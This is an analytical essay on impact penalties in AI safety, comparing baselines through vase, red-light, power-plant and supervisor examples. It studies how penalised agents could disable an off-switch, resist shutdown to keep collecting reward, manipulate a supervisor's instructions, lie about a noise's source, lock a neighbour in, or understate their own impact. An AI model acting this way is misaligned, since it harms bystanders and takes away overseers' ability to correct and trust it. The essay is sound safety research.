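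The argument for not penalizing an AI that stands by is that the penalty should not have to cover everything designers want. An AI that doesn't know what people value cannot tell a vandal from a customer, so it is safer if the penalty gives it no reason to stop either of them. Designers who want rescues can reward them as part of the task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses a measure that does include human preferences, and treats the value of the world with no agent deployed as the line between benefit and detriment. If people want the vase whole, stopping the vandal raises the value above that line. An AI that does nothing stays at the line as long as its presence changes nothing, so even this measure does not count standing by as a detriment.

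## What if the AI itself set the harm going?

Suppose a vase is safe until the AI pushes it off the roof of a tall building, and it will take ten steps to land. With discounted rollouts and $\gamma = 0.99$, the stepwise baseline penalizes the push by $\gamma^{10}$, or about 0.90. The next comparison starts with the vase already falling. From then on, the vase breaks after a noop, just as it would if a vandal had pushed it, so the baseline includes the harm the AI itself caused.

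The results for a vandal's damage therefore also apply to damage the AI causes. The AI gets no penalty for watching the vase fall. Smashing it in mid-air one step after the push adds a penalty of only 0.09, because the vase had nine steps left before it broke anyway. Catching it adds no penalty under truncated differences and 0.91 under absolute ones.

The penalties add up correctly as long as the AI only makes things worse, but not when it makes things better. After discounting, the penalties for pushing the vase and then smashing it in mid-air add up to the penalty for smashing an untouched vase at that moment. If improvements counted as negative penalties, catching the vase would cancel the whole 0.90. Truncated differences cancel none of it, and absolute differences add a second penalty of the same size.

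Crediting the AI for every gain would bring back interference, because the AI would also get credit for stopping the vandal or taking away a customer's sushi. To give credit only for stopping harm that the AI started, the penalty would need a record of who started it, and the stepwise baseline goes back only one step. Damage by a helper that the AI built raises the same problem, because once the helper is running, it also acts when the AI does nothing (a noop).

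### A car approaching a red light

In a 2020 post under the username Vika, Krakovna gives the example of an AI that earns a reward for driving along a straight road from A to B. In state $s_0$ the car is parked at A. Accelerating leads to $s_1$, in which the car is rolling at constant speed towards a red light with a pedestrian on the crossing. If the AI takes the noop in $s_1$, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian ($s_2$), then carries on to $s_3$. To avoid hitting the pedestrian, the AI has to brake ($s_4$) and then accelerate again ($s_5$).

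When the AI accelerates, the car hits the pedestrian one step later in the rollout from $s_1$, while she stays alive in the rollout from the parked car. If her life counts as one unit, the penalty for accelerating is $\gamma$, or 0.99. The noop in $s_1$ has no penalty, as always. If the AI brakes instead, the comparison is between $s_4$, where she is alive, and $s_2$, where she is dead. Truncated differences ignore that gain, and absolute differences penalize it by 1.

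| Baseline | Differences | Stay parked | Run the light | Stop at the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, no rollouts | Truncated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, no rollouts | Absolute | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Stepwise, discounted rollouts | Truncated | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Stepwise, discounted rollouts | Absolute | 0 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| Initial inaction | Either | 0 | 99 | 0 |

(The figures are discounted totals and cover only the pedestrian.)

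With rollouts, the AI is penalized for the death when it sets off, whether or not the death happens. Suppose $\beta = 10$. If the reward for reaching B is 5, the AI stays parked, although it could have driven there and stopped at the light without hurting anybody. If the reward is 20, the AI sets off and runs the light, because braking would delay the reward without reducing the penalty. Under the initial inaction baseline, with $\beta$ divided by 100 to allow for the repeated penalties, the AI sets off in both cases and stops for the pedestrian.

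The stepwise penalty does give the AI a reason to fit an automatic brake before it sets off. The car would then stop at the light even if the AI took only noops, so the pedestrian would survive in the rollout from $s_1$ and accelerating would incur no penalty. The penalty therefore gives the AI a reason to set up arrangements that stay safe without its intervention, but no reason to step in once a dangerous one is running.

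Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the 2017 paper on low impact with Levinstein, commented that the example shows why a penalty must take meaning into account, since killing a pedestrian is bad and startling a pigeon off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure should handle this difference, because killing a pedestrian closes off more options than startling a pigeon. She was pointing to a fault in the baseline, which gives the AI no reason to undo a delayed effect of any size.

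### An open door and a half-built power plant

In the red-light example, the AI's own car does the damage. Krakovna and colleagues work through a milder case in which the AI only lets something else do it. The AI must open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The AI incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

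Without rollouts, the AI can avoid being penalized even once. Under one-step attainable utility, it can open the door and walk away with no penalty for the vase, just as it could nudge a vase to the edge of a belt and let it fall. The one-step penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* could fail to penalize the harm to the vase in the same way if the agent's learned values were accurate.

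For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode. Their only support for this is the worked example, since none of the gridworlds in their 2020 experiments contains harm that the agent sets going and could still prevent.

Adam Gleave, an AI researcher, suggested a third case, in which an AI has to build a nuclear power plant. It has finished the reactor, which will soon start running, but not the safety features. If the AI stops work now, the plant will leak radiation over the surrounding area. Under the stepwise-inaction baseline, the leak is the default outcome, so the AI is not penalized for letting it happen. If the penalty counts absolute differences from the baseline, the AI is penalized for preventing the leak.

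The penalty depends on the order in which the AI does the work. If the leak counts as one unit and there is no discounting, an AI that builds the reactor first gets a penalty of 1 when the leak enters the forecast and, under absolute differences, another 1 when it adds the safety features. An AI that builds the safety features first gets no penalty for the leak and ends up with the same plant. This is a useful incentive when a safe order exists, but some tasks don't have one. A driver can't brake before the car moves, and a surgeon can't close a wound before making it.

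Gleave's case also covers harm that the AI discovers late. Suppose the AI lays a pipe that it believes is sound, and months later finds a crack that will flood the building. The AI received no penalty when it laid the pipe, because its forecast didn't include a flood. By the time it finds the crack, the flood is already the default outcome, so the AI is never penalized for it, even if its forecasts have since improved.

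### Comparing with the start instead

The initial inaction baseline penalizes the AI in all these cases. If the AI had done nothing since the start, the pedestrian would be alive, the vase whole, the land around the plant clean and the building dry. The penalty for each harm applies at every step from the moment the harm happens, and there is no penalty for a harm that the AI prevents in time. This holds even for the cracked pipe, because the comparison does not depend on what the AI expected when it laid the pipe.

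The protection depends on when the baseline starts. If the AI takes over a car that a human has already set rolling towards the crossing, the pedestrian also dies in the do-nothing history, so the penalty doesn't count the death as the AI's effect. The same happens if the AI itself accelerates the car and somebody then restarts the AI with a new baseline, even though the original baseline would have attributed the collision to the AI.

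The drawback is offsetting, as when the agents in the vase experiment put a rescued vase back on the belt. A penalty that gives the AI a reason to close the door may also give it a reason to carry the shopping back to the store, because the shopping would have stayed on the shelf if the AI had done nothing. Under absolute differences, the penalty that makes the AI finish the plant's safety features can also make it dismantle the plant after collecting its reward.

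Vika's post presents this as a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. Whether the AI should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task's purpose. The AI should close the door after opening it, because that was only a means of getting to the store, but it should leave the vase off the belt, because taking it off was the point of the task. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo the effect in both cases, and the initial inaction baseline creates it in both, because neither baseline includes information about the task's purpose.

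Offsetting becomes more dangerous with time because, as Naiff and Goel point out, people may have made decisions that rely on a change the AI made long ago. If an AI built a footbridge ten years ago and families have since moved to the far bank, removing it would restore the river to its old state but cut them off. Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the AI chooses a whole policy for a limited window and compares it with doing nothing over that window. The AI would then close a door it had opened within the window but leave an old bridge standing. They note, however, that this approach can miss effects that occur after the window ends. If one window ends while the car is between A and the light, the next begins with the car already rolling, so the pedestrian's death is again the default outcome.

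Undiscounted relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline seems to avoid the trade-off in some cases, and Krakovna and colleagues list it among the best performers across their worlds. Its truncated form penalises only permanent losses, so the AI should close the door to save the vase from the wind and has no reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt. But the AI still offsets when the task itself causes a permanent loss after a delay. Suppose it earns its reward for lighting the fuse in a planned demolition. The building's collapse would bring a penalty at every later step, so the AI can collect the reward and then put out the fuse. This combination also leaves reversible changes unpenalised and, in the earlier experiments, led the agent to disable its off-switch.

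### Rewarding work that stays done

Krakovna would extend the per-step reward for an intact vase to other tasks, rewarding the AI for every state in which its task is complete. She argues that a task reward can reasonably be expected to cover what the AI should do, including the effects that make the task worth doing, even though it cannot list everything the AI should not do. An AI that gets a reward for each step at the store, or for each step at B, has a reason to stay there. It also has a reason to close the door and stop at the light on the way, because it gets no reward for a broken vase or a dead pedestrian.

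Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. The first is that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the AI ignore side effects. Suppose $\beta = 1$, each vase counts as one unit under absolute differences, and the AI has to take a crate of one to ten vases off a belt. To stop the AI from putting back a full crate, the reward must exceed 10 per step, so the designer sets it at 11. If the crate holds only one vase, the AI nets 10 per step for keeping it safe, so it would break nine other vases if that were the only way to save it.

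Many tasks also have no moment of completion. A delivery robot gets a small reward for each parcel, and there is no clear set of states in which "the deliveries stay done". Finally, an AI that keeps getting reward after it has finished has a new reason to avoid being switched off. If it gets a single reward for finishing, it loses nothing by being switched off afterwards, but if it gets 1 per step with $\gamma = 0.99$, staying on is worth up to 100 before penalties.

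Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing the distinction from a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The baseline would stop the AI from undoing the effects of reaching the goal but let it undo everything else. The rescued vase is an effect of reaching the goal and the open door is not, so the rule handles both examples correctly. The power plant is harder because its radioactive waste is also an effect of reaching the goal, so the rule would stop the AI from removing the waste as well as from cutting off the electricity. The method needs a causal graph of the environment and a definite goal, and Lindner and colleagues call offsetting an unsolved problem.

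### Restarting the baseline after a reward

Krakovna instead proposed restarting the do-nothing history at each task reward. She specified in a comment that the AI's noops must then run forward from the rewarded state. Using that state itself as the baseline would create an initial-state baseline, with its incentive to interfere. She also added inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode, to catch harm that hasn't happened yet.

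In the red-light example, this works if the only reward comes at B. Until then the baseline is a parked car, so the AI has a reason to brake. It also works for the demolition, because the burning fuse becomes part of the baseline as soon as the AI collects its reward, so putting the fuse out no longer lowers the penalty.

The repaired baseline fails if the designer adds a small reward at a checkpoint between A and the light. When the AI passes the checkpoint at speed, the do-nothing history restarts with the car already rolling. The rollouts give the AI a penalty of 0.99 for the pedestrian at that moment, and afterwards it has no reason to brake. The baseline fails in the same way in the power plant example if the AI receives its reward when the reactor is ready but the safety features are not. This is why Krakovna requires that the AI receive no reward for progress alone. If the AI received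 a reward at every step, the history would restart at every step, and the repaired baseline would be the same as the stepwise baseline with rollouts.

### Sampling one baseline state

The initial inaction baseline has a technical drawback that the stepwise one lacks. Finding the right point in the do-nothing history requires counting the steps since the start, so the penalty depends on more than the present state and action. It therefore lacks the Markov property, which standard reinforcement-learning methods assume. Krakovna suggests restoring this property by picking one state at random from the do-nothing history and using it as the baseline throughout.

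When harm is already under way, the sampled state can be the wrong one. The vandal, for example, will break the first vase at step 10. If the sample comes from before step 10, the vase is whole in the baseline. The AI then incurs a discounted total penalty of 90.4 if it stands by, and avoids that penalty by stopping him, as it does under the initial-state baseline. If the sample comes from step 10 or later, the vase is broken in the baseline. Truncated differences then let the AI break the vase at once without penalty. Absolute differences penalize it for every step on which the vase is still whole, so breaking the vase immediately reduces its penalty by 9.6. The red-light example doesn't show this problem, because the car is parked and the pedestrian alive in every state the program could sample.

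Krakovna's other version avoids the mismatch. The program picks a random number $N$, runs the AI's policy and the do-nothing policy for $N$ steps each, and compares the results. If the chance of each $N$ matches the discount weights, the expected penalty for breaking the vandal's vase $n$ steps early is $1-\gamma^n$, the same as with discounted rollouts. The penalty is 0.99 for running the light and 0 for stopping, as it should be.

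This version needs a complete model of the environment, whereas inaction rollouts only require predicting what follows a noop. It also makes its forecast once, at the start, so it would miss the cracked pipe. If the program made a new forecast after the AI found the crack, both policies would start from a building with a cracked pipe, and the AI's own mistake would again count as background.

### Would the AI agree with its later self?

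In a comment on Vika's post, Armstrong argued that the stepwise penalty is also time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent under it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. Anyone who controls the restriction can then take reward from the agent in exchange for something it wouldn't need if it were time-consistent.

In Armstrong's example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and the only auxiliary goal is to reach a red one. The direct route takes 8 steps and passes within three squares of the red button, so the robot's ability to reach red rises and falls along the way, and it incurs a penalty for every change. A 46-step detour keeps it at least seven squares away. Armstrong then lets the robot block its own ability to move south for a while. With that move blocked, the robot would take equally long to reach the red button from wherever it stands, so the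 direct route incurs little penalty. The robot never intended to press the red button, and it blocks the move only to change what it could have done.

A robot that patrols past the red button shows how large the effect can be. At a distance of $d$ steps, the auxiliary goal is worth $\gamma^d$. Walking from seven steps away to three and back costs

$$2\,(\gamma^3-\gamma^7) = 0.076$$

with $\gamma = 0.99$. A hundred patrols cost 7.6 before discounting. If the robot first locks itself out of the red button's room for good, it pays $\gamma^7$, or 0.93, and every patrol after that is free.

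Armstrong later concluded that the problem comes from deviation measures such as attainable utility, which estimate how well the agent could do if it acted optimally from then on. He had also considered whether the cause was the stepwise baseline, which restarts at every step and so might lead the agent to work against its later self. He showed that the initial-state and initial inaction baselines have the same problem. If the measure does not depend on the agent's available actions, the penalty is an ordinary reward that depends on the present state and perhaps the previous one, and the agent gains nothing by restricting its own future actions.

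By this diagnosis, the red-light failure is a separate fault. If the penalty counts only whether the pedestrian is alive and the rollouts use noops, the AI plans from the start to run the light and still prefers that bad plan when it reaches the light.

They can disagree if the designer adopts Lindner and colleagues' suggestion and has the rollouts follow the AI's actual policy. An AI that was sure to brake would then get no penalty for setting off. But braking in $s_1$ still doesn't reduce its penalty, so it runs the light, and an accurate forecast gives it a penalty of 0.99 at the start. With $\beta = 10$, the AI at A would give up to 9.9 in reward to force its later self to brake.

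*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* offers a way out by fixing in a contract both the safe default and the policy that follows it. If the contract names braking as the default at a red light, and the later policy also obeys red lights, setting off is free and running the light costs the full amount. Somebody has to write those terms for each task. (The "time-consistent" in the title concerns how a measure of risk ranks outcomes at different dates, which is a different property from Armstrong's.)

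Armstrong qualified his diagnosis by noting that a designer can describe a blocked move either as a smaller set of actions or as a new state of the world in which the move has no effect. Under the second description, the agent counts as time-consistent because it is only changing the world, but it behaves exactly as before. The automatic brake can likewise be described as the AI binding its later self or as the AI improving the car.

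## What if the other agent reacts to the AI, or might have held back?

So far we have assumed that the vandal will definitely strike and ignores the AI. A real vandal might hesitate, and can see what the robot is doing.

Suppose he has raised his hammer over the first vase and will bring it down in this step with probability $p$. If he doesn't, he goes home for good. The AI strikes in the same step. With probability $p$ the vase would have broken anyway and the charge is 0. Otherwise it would have survived and the charge is 1. The expected charge is therefore

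$$p \cdot 0 + (1-p) \cdot 1 = 1-p$$

or 0.1 at $p = 0.9$. Joining in ($p = 1$) and adding ($p = 0$) are the two ends of this scale. The initial-state baseline gives the same extra charge at each step, because an AI that strikes incurs a penalty of 1 and an AI that stands by incurs $p$ on average. With $\beta = 10$ and a reward of 2 for striking, the AI strikes once $p$ is above 0.8.

A persistent threat lowers the penalty much further. Suppose the vandal stays in the room and has a 10% chance of breaking the vase at each step, including this one. Without rollouts, the stepwise penalty for breaking the vase now is 0.9, because the vase would probably have survived this step. With discounted rollouts and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is only 0.083, because the vase would almost certainly have broken within fifty steps. Even a 1% risk per step halves the penalty. Most fragile things face some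 such risk, for example from a clumsy cat, so an AI can receive a smaller penalty for breaking them even when nobody intends harm.

### Two worlds, two coin tosses

The penalty of $1-p$ depends on how the program handles chance. Suppose it simulates the actual world and the baseline world separately, with a fresh random draw for the vandal in each. An AI that stands by can then be penalized when the draws differ. At $p = 0.9$, the vase is broken only in the actual world with probability 0.09, and only in the baseline with the same probability. The expected penalty for doing nothing is therefore 0.09 with truncated differences and 0.18 with absolute ones, while the expected penalty for striking the vase is 0.1 with either. Under absolute differences, the AI would lower its expected penalty by breaking the vase, because that makes the outcome in the actual world certain.

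Using the same random draw in both worlds fixes this. For the same reason, results from deterministic environments may not hold in random ones. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their 2020 method creates no incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, and they discuss the random case separately.

Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities instead of single histories, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. The idea was meant for chaotic surroundings. If any movement by a robot changes next month's weather, every action seems to have a huge effect when compared with a single history in which the robot does nothing, but the probability of a storm may be the same in both cases. For the vase, the AI's blow raises the probability of breakage from $p$ to 1, a difference of $1-p$, and a noop changes nothing. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that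 had implemented the idea.

The designer would still have to choose how to measure the distance between two sets of probabilities. One standard choice, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the actual outcome from the baseline, gives $-\ln p$. This is 0.105 at $p = 0.9$ and 4.6 at $p = 0.01$, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. The divergence of the baseline from the actual outcome is infinite for every $p$ below 1. Comparing probabilities can also miss harm the AI does itself. An AI could lock the vandal out and then break the vase with probability 0.9. The probabilities would match the baseline, so the AI would get no penalty for the vase.

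### When the AI supplies the probability

In practice $p$ comes from the AI's own model of the vandal. If the true figure is 0.1 and the model gives 0.9, the penalty for striking, before multiplying by $\beta$, is 0.1 instead of 0.9. With $\beta = 10$, the full penalty is 1 instead of 9, so a reward of 5 makes the AI break a vase it would otherwise have left alone. The mistake is also hard to discover, because once the AI has struck, nobody can observe whether the vandal would have.

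Naiff and Goel point out that the AI has an incentive to underestimate its impact, because its own world model produces both the baseline and the deviation from it. They think this incentive is stronger than the usual one to tamper with a reward signal, since underestimating its impact also helps the AI achieve its goals in the world. They found little research on the problem.

In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018), the post that proposed an early version of attainable utility preservation, Turner was less worried. He guessed that an agent with a terrible model would seldom have a large impact unless someone placed it near the means to cause one. He also considered an agent that wrongly expects to stay switched on and then sees a human preparing the off-switch. The stepwise baseline updates to the new forecast, so the agent has no reason to force events back to what it had expected.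 In the vandal example, $p$ jumps towards 1 when the AI sees the hammer start to fall, and the AI's penalty for striking the vase drops towards 0, so an AI that wants the vase broken does better to wait until then.

Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately use an AI's assumptions about another agent. In their example, a laser has to deflect an asteroid, which a single low-impact AI would refuse to do. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical, and each judges its impact as if the other were off. The laser would then miss, so giving the right coordinate counts as low impact. Both AIs give the right coordinates, and the laser hits. The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other working.

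The AI avoids a penalty by assuming the other agent would break the vase anyway, if either could break it alone, or by assuming the other agent won't act, if the harm requires both.

### A vandal who watches

In this version, the vandal responds to the AI. If the AI does nothing, he breaks the first vase at step 0 and leaves, and the second vase survives. The AI might change that in three ways.

- **He stands down.** The AI strikes the first vase at step 0. He sees that the job is done and lowers his hammer.
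- **He is encouraged.** The AI strikes the first vase along with him. He enjoys the company, stays, and breaks the second vase ten steps later.
- **He is prompted.** Before his hammer falls, the AI tells him that the second vase is worth more. He spares the first and breaks the second ten steps later.

The charges below use truncated differences, one unit per vase and $\gamma = 0.99$, and assume that the forecasts are right.

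| Vandal's reaction | Initial state, extra total | Initial inaction, total | Stepwise, no rollouts | Stepwise, discounted rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encouraged | 90.4 | 90.4 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Prompted | −9.6 | 90.4 | 0 | 0.90 |

When the vandal stands down, the AI's penalty is zero under both inaction baselines only because they include a blow he never struck. If the program replayed what he actually did and removed only the AI's blow, the vase would survive in the baseline and the penalty would be 1.

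In the earlier sections, joining in added no penalty because striking and standing by led to the same state. If a blow can encourage the vandal, the two states are the same only if the state description leaves out what he has seen. A model that records his position but not his mood would forecast the same future after a blow as after a noop, and the stepwise penalty would fall from 0.90 to 0.

The figure for the prompted vandal is negative because one vase breaks either way, but it breaks ten steps later if the AI speaks up. The initial-state baseline therefore rewards the AI for pointing him at the vase nobody was threatening. Using absolute differences raises the other three penalties in that row to 190.4, 1 and 1.90, because it also counts the survival of the first vase. Relative reachability penalizes the exchange less. Krakovna and colleagues calculate an undiscounted penalty of 0.25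 for having one vase broken in place of the other, half the penalty for breaking a vase in an undamaged room. A measure that only counted how many states the AI could still reach would give 0.

The variants need different knowledge of the vandal:

| Baseline | What the penalty needs to know about him |
|---|---|
| Initial state | Nothing, since it compares the room with a record |
| Initial inaction | How he would have behaved if the AI had never acted |
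| Stepwise, no rollouts | His next move after a noop |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | His future course after the AI's action, and after a noop |

An AI that plans ahead needs to predict what he will do under any of these baselines. But under the initial-state and initial inaction baselines, the AI is penalized for the second vase when he breaks it, even if it didn't predict that he would. With stepwise rollouts, the AI is never penalized for a reaction that the forecast missed, as with the cracked pipe. The initial inaction baseline, however, depends on how people would have behaved without the AI, which becomes harder to know the longer the AI has been active.

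The main experiments don't test any of this. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what follows a noop, and Turner and colleagues did the same for their planning agents. The diner and the pacing human in their gridworlds don't change their plans in response to the agent.

A designer can replace some of the forecasting with feedback after the event. *The Helpful Agent Problem* also tested telling language-model agents about errors their favours had caused downstream. One version listed every file edited in the last round if anything had broken, and the other traced the breakage to the exact code responsible. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours but do so more safely, whereas the penalty worked partly by making them less helpful.

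### Restraining people or acting through them

If the penalty covers people's reactions, the AI has a reason to control those reactions. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 5 for drilling holes for a shelf, and the noise will provoke a neighbour into smashing a vase ten steps later. With $\beta = 10$ and discounted rollouts, the penalty for drilling is 9.0, so the AI doesn't drill. But if the measure tracks only vases, the AI can first lock the neighbour in his flat to protect the vase, then drill without a penalty and get the reward of 5. Turner called such an agent "clingy" because it prevents other people's effects as well as its own.

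Leaving the neighbour's actions out of the penalty removes the reason to lock him in. But if the AI gets the reward of 5 when the vase is smashed, it can avoid the penalty of 10 for smashing it by provoking the neighbour into doing so. Turner described this trade-off in 2018: an AI penalised for other agents' actions will restrain them, but if those actions are left out of the penalty, it will get other agents to cause the harm instead.

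Turner had tried to separate the AI's effects from a human's by holding the human's behaviour fixed. In this version's do-nothing world, the human acts as if he had seen the AI act. That works as long as the AI doesn't change what the human is able to do. It fails when the AI pushes a vase within the human's reach and he decides to break it. In the do-nothing world the vase isn't there for him to hit, so the AI is penalised for his decision. Turner's final version, the step-by-step one he applied to the asteroid, was meant to penalise the AI only for its own effects, which left it free to bring about other effects through the human. Turner doubted that any rule without value judgements could distinguish an AI that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one whose action is followed by a person breaking a vase for his own reasons.

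Krakovna, commenting on the proposal, agreed that ignoring human reactions would encourage manipulation. She was less sure that a penalty covering those reactions would encourage the AI to put people in stasis, since stasis is itself a large effect. Such a penalty might instead teach the AI to avoid undue influence over people. In the drilling example, a measure that tracked the neighbour's freedom as well as the vase would penalize the locked door. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset.

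Krakovna illustrated that difficulty with an AI that deflects an asteroid. Everything people do afterwards departs from a do-nothing history in which they are dead, so the AI has a reason to undo the rescue. She suggested that the choice might be between avoiding offsetting, with the stepwise baseline, and avoiding manipulation, with the initial inaction baseline. In a further comment, she said that the stepwise baseline's problem with delayed effects also applies to an action's influence on people. Turner replied that his simulations continued indefinitely after each step, but he conceded that the model would have to be very good to catch such effects.

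A few months later, in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner argued that attainable utility preservation avoids both problems in the trade-off. Its baseline changes with events, and doing nothing always has the lowest penalty, so the agent has no general reason to stop people from acting. Yet he also listed "clinginess and concealment" among the ways to game the penalty, in which the agent reduces the impact of people's reactions to its plans. The AI with the drill could do this by drilling quietly, which is considerate, or by lying about the source of the noise. It would keep its reward in both cases if the vase survived.

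To fix this, Turner added a rule that penalizes any action that doesn't bring the agent closer to its own goal than doing nothing would. The rule would penalize locking the neighbour in, since that doesn't help put up the shelf. But if the neighbour were about to come round and unplug the drill, the rule would not penalize this, because locking him in would then help the agent put up the shelf.

Attainable utility has another weakness when people are involved. It measures what the AI itself can do, and Naiff and Goel note that a limit on the AI's own power can fail if the AI builds a helper or persuades a human to act for it. Their abilities don't count as the AI's. The measure can miss this gain in power but still register a loss, such as when the persuaded human breaks a vase and the AI can no longer keep it whole.

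### Manipulating the supervisor, or everyone else

Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, turned the two sides of the trade-off into test cases. In one, a system receives a task each day from its supervisor. One evening it works out that tomorrow's task will probably be something drastic, such as bringing on a new ice age. It can do nothing or manipulate the supervisor into asking for something mild, such as setting the table. Filan thought the right answer could depend on whether the designers trust the supervisor more than the impact measure, but that a system should not manipulate a trusted operator.

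In the other case, the best way to achieve the system's goal is to release nanobots that eat the world, and making a tasty sandwich is almost as good. The system should make the sandwich, but it could also release the nanobots itself or say something that leads people to build and release them.

As Filan understood it, every published method failed the supervisor case in its default form, but the system made the sandwich under all the methods he knew of. He suggested that the supervisor case might be harder because the manipulation changes the instructions, which in turn change what the system itself does next.

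A reader asked whether a stepwise baseline would pass the supervisor case. Filan first said it would not, then withdrew his answer because the usual rollouts consist of noops. An idle system doesn't cause an ice age whatever the supervisor asks for, so manipulating the supervisor doesn't reduce the penalty that evening.

A system that plans ahead can still gain from influencing what its supervisor asks for. Suppose it gets a reward of 5 for completing any task. If the supervisor asks for an ice age, the penalty far exceeds the reward, so the system refuses and gets 0. If it talks him into asking for a laid table instead, it gets the 5 with almost no penalty. The incentive comes from tomorrow's reward and penalty together, and it remains under any of the three baselines as long as the ice age carries a large penalty and the table a small one.

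The good result in the sandwich case depends on using rollouts and on the model predicting that people will build the nanobots, because only then does the penalty for the persuasive words include them. A stepwise penalty that measures only the state of the world, without rollouts, leaves out the nanobots just as it leaves out the vase on the belt.

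## Is "someone else would have done it" a good excuse?

An AI that strikes a vase together with a vandal gets no extra penalty under any of the three baselines, because the vase would have broken at that step without its help. People also excuse their actions by saying that the harm would have happened anyway. A scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons may agree that it would be better if nobody did such work, but add, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he refuses. The philosopher Glover (2003) gives this example in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He notes that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or to supervise a gas chamber, so people could use the same excuse for almost any wrong.

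As an argument, the excuse looks like this:

1. A person answers only for the difference that his act makes.
2. This act made no difference.
3. So he does not answer for it.

An inaction baseline tests whether line 2 is true. Line 1 is a moral claim that combines two ideas: that harming someone means making things worse for them, and that an act that harms nobody is not wrong.

On what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm, as Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall for someone if they would have been better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur. The agent may still act in that world. If a robot breaks a vase with its right arm, and would otherwise have used its left, the account implies that the blow with the right arm made nothing worse. A stepwise baseline avoids this result by always replacing the action with a noop.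 But if the robot joins in breaking a vase that someone else would have broken anyway, its blow did no harm on both the account and the baseline.

Rescue cases show why someone might judge an act by the difference it makes. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water, whom four people can save by standing on a platform that works a lift. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people by himself. The lift doesn't need a fifth person, so if he joins the others, those ten die and no more miners are saved. Sharing the credit equally would still favour joining, because each of the five would count as saving twenty miners. Parfit concludes that we should judge benefit and harm by comparing the outcomes of the acts a person could have chosen. He accepts that this departs from ordinary speech, since on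 his definition a rescuer does not benefit a man whom somebody else would certainly have saved.

### Two killers and one victim

Parfit then gives a case that seems to refute the definition. X and Y shoot a man at the same time, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference given the other, so by the definition neither X nor Y harms him. If an act that harms nobody cannot be wrong, both killers are innocent, which Parfit calls absurd.

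He keeps the definition of harm and gives up the other idea. He claims that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The people responsible are the smallest group who would have spared the victim if they had all acted differently. It has to be the smallest group because the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, and Fred Astaire had nothing to do with it.

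Under this test, an AI is to blame for breaking the vase if it would have struck whatever the vandal did. But a penalised AI often wouldn't have struck an unthreatened vase. If its reward for striking is small, it strikes only when the vandal is about to. The vase would then have survived if the vandal had stayed at home, so the smallest group is the vandal alone.

One of Parfit's cases has the same structure. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y knows this and does something that saves another person's life but kills the man immediately and painlessly. Y would not have acted this way without the poison, so X alone harms the man, and Parfit says Y does what he ought to do.

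That verdict is easy to accept when Y saves a life. But suppose Y kills the dying man for five pounds, and would never have killed a healthy man for so little. He still makes things no worse for the victim and still acts only because of the poison, so the same reasoning excuses him. The penalised AI is much more like this Y than the one who saves a life. Under Parfit's test, an AI that ignores its penalty is therefore at fault, but one that responds to the penalty by waiting for a vandal is not.

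The test also has trouble when there are more helpers than needed. If all five rescuers stand on the platform, the miners would have died if any two had stayed away. Ten different pairs therefore tie as the smallest group, and the test gives no way to choose among them. The same thing happens when five vandals topple a statue that four could have toppled.

Four years later Parfit changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a draft he labelled very rough, he wrote that the mistake had been his own and that "we never need to appeal to these effects". The draft begins by separating objective from subjective rightness. What the killers could know gives another reason to condemn them. If X is only 99% sure that Y will fire and hit, his shot has a 1% chance of making the difference between life and death. Parfit's book had already argued that even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance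 of deciding an American presidential election can justify voting, because the result affects two hundred million people.

The stepwise baseline already accounts for this reply. If the vandal would strike with probability $p$, the agent's expected penalty for striking is $1-p$. The agent avoids the penalty entirely only if it is certain, and right, that the vandal would have struck anyway.

*Overdetermination and Obligation* argues against Parfit's group view and suggests that intentions separate right from wrong in these cases. X and Y would then presumably be guilty because each meant to kill. The penalties in the main papers cannot make this distinction because they depend only on the states that follow, so a robot that hits the doomed vase on purpose gets the same penalty as one that stumbles into it.

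### Could a better account of harm convict them both?

Some philosophers would rather repair the account of harm than rely on groups or intentions. Their account has to handle both joining in, which is a case of overdetermination, where two sufficient causes act together, and speeding up, which is a case of pre-emption, where one cause acts first and so the other has no effect.

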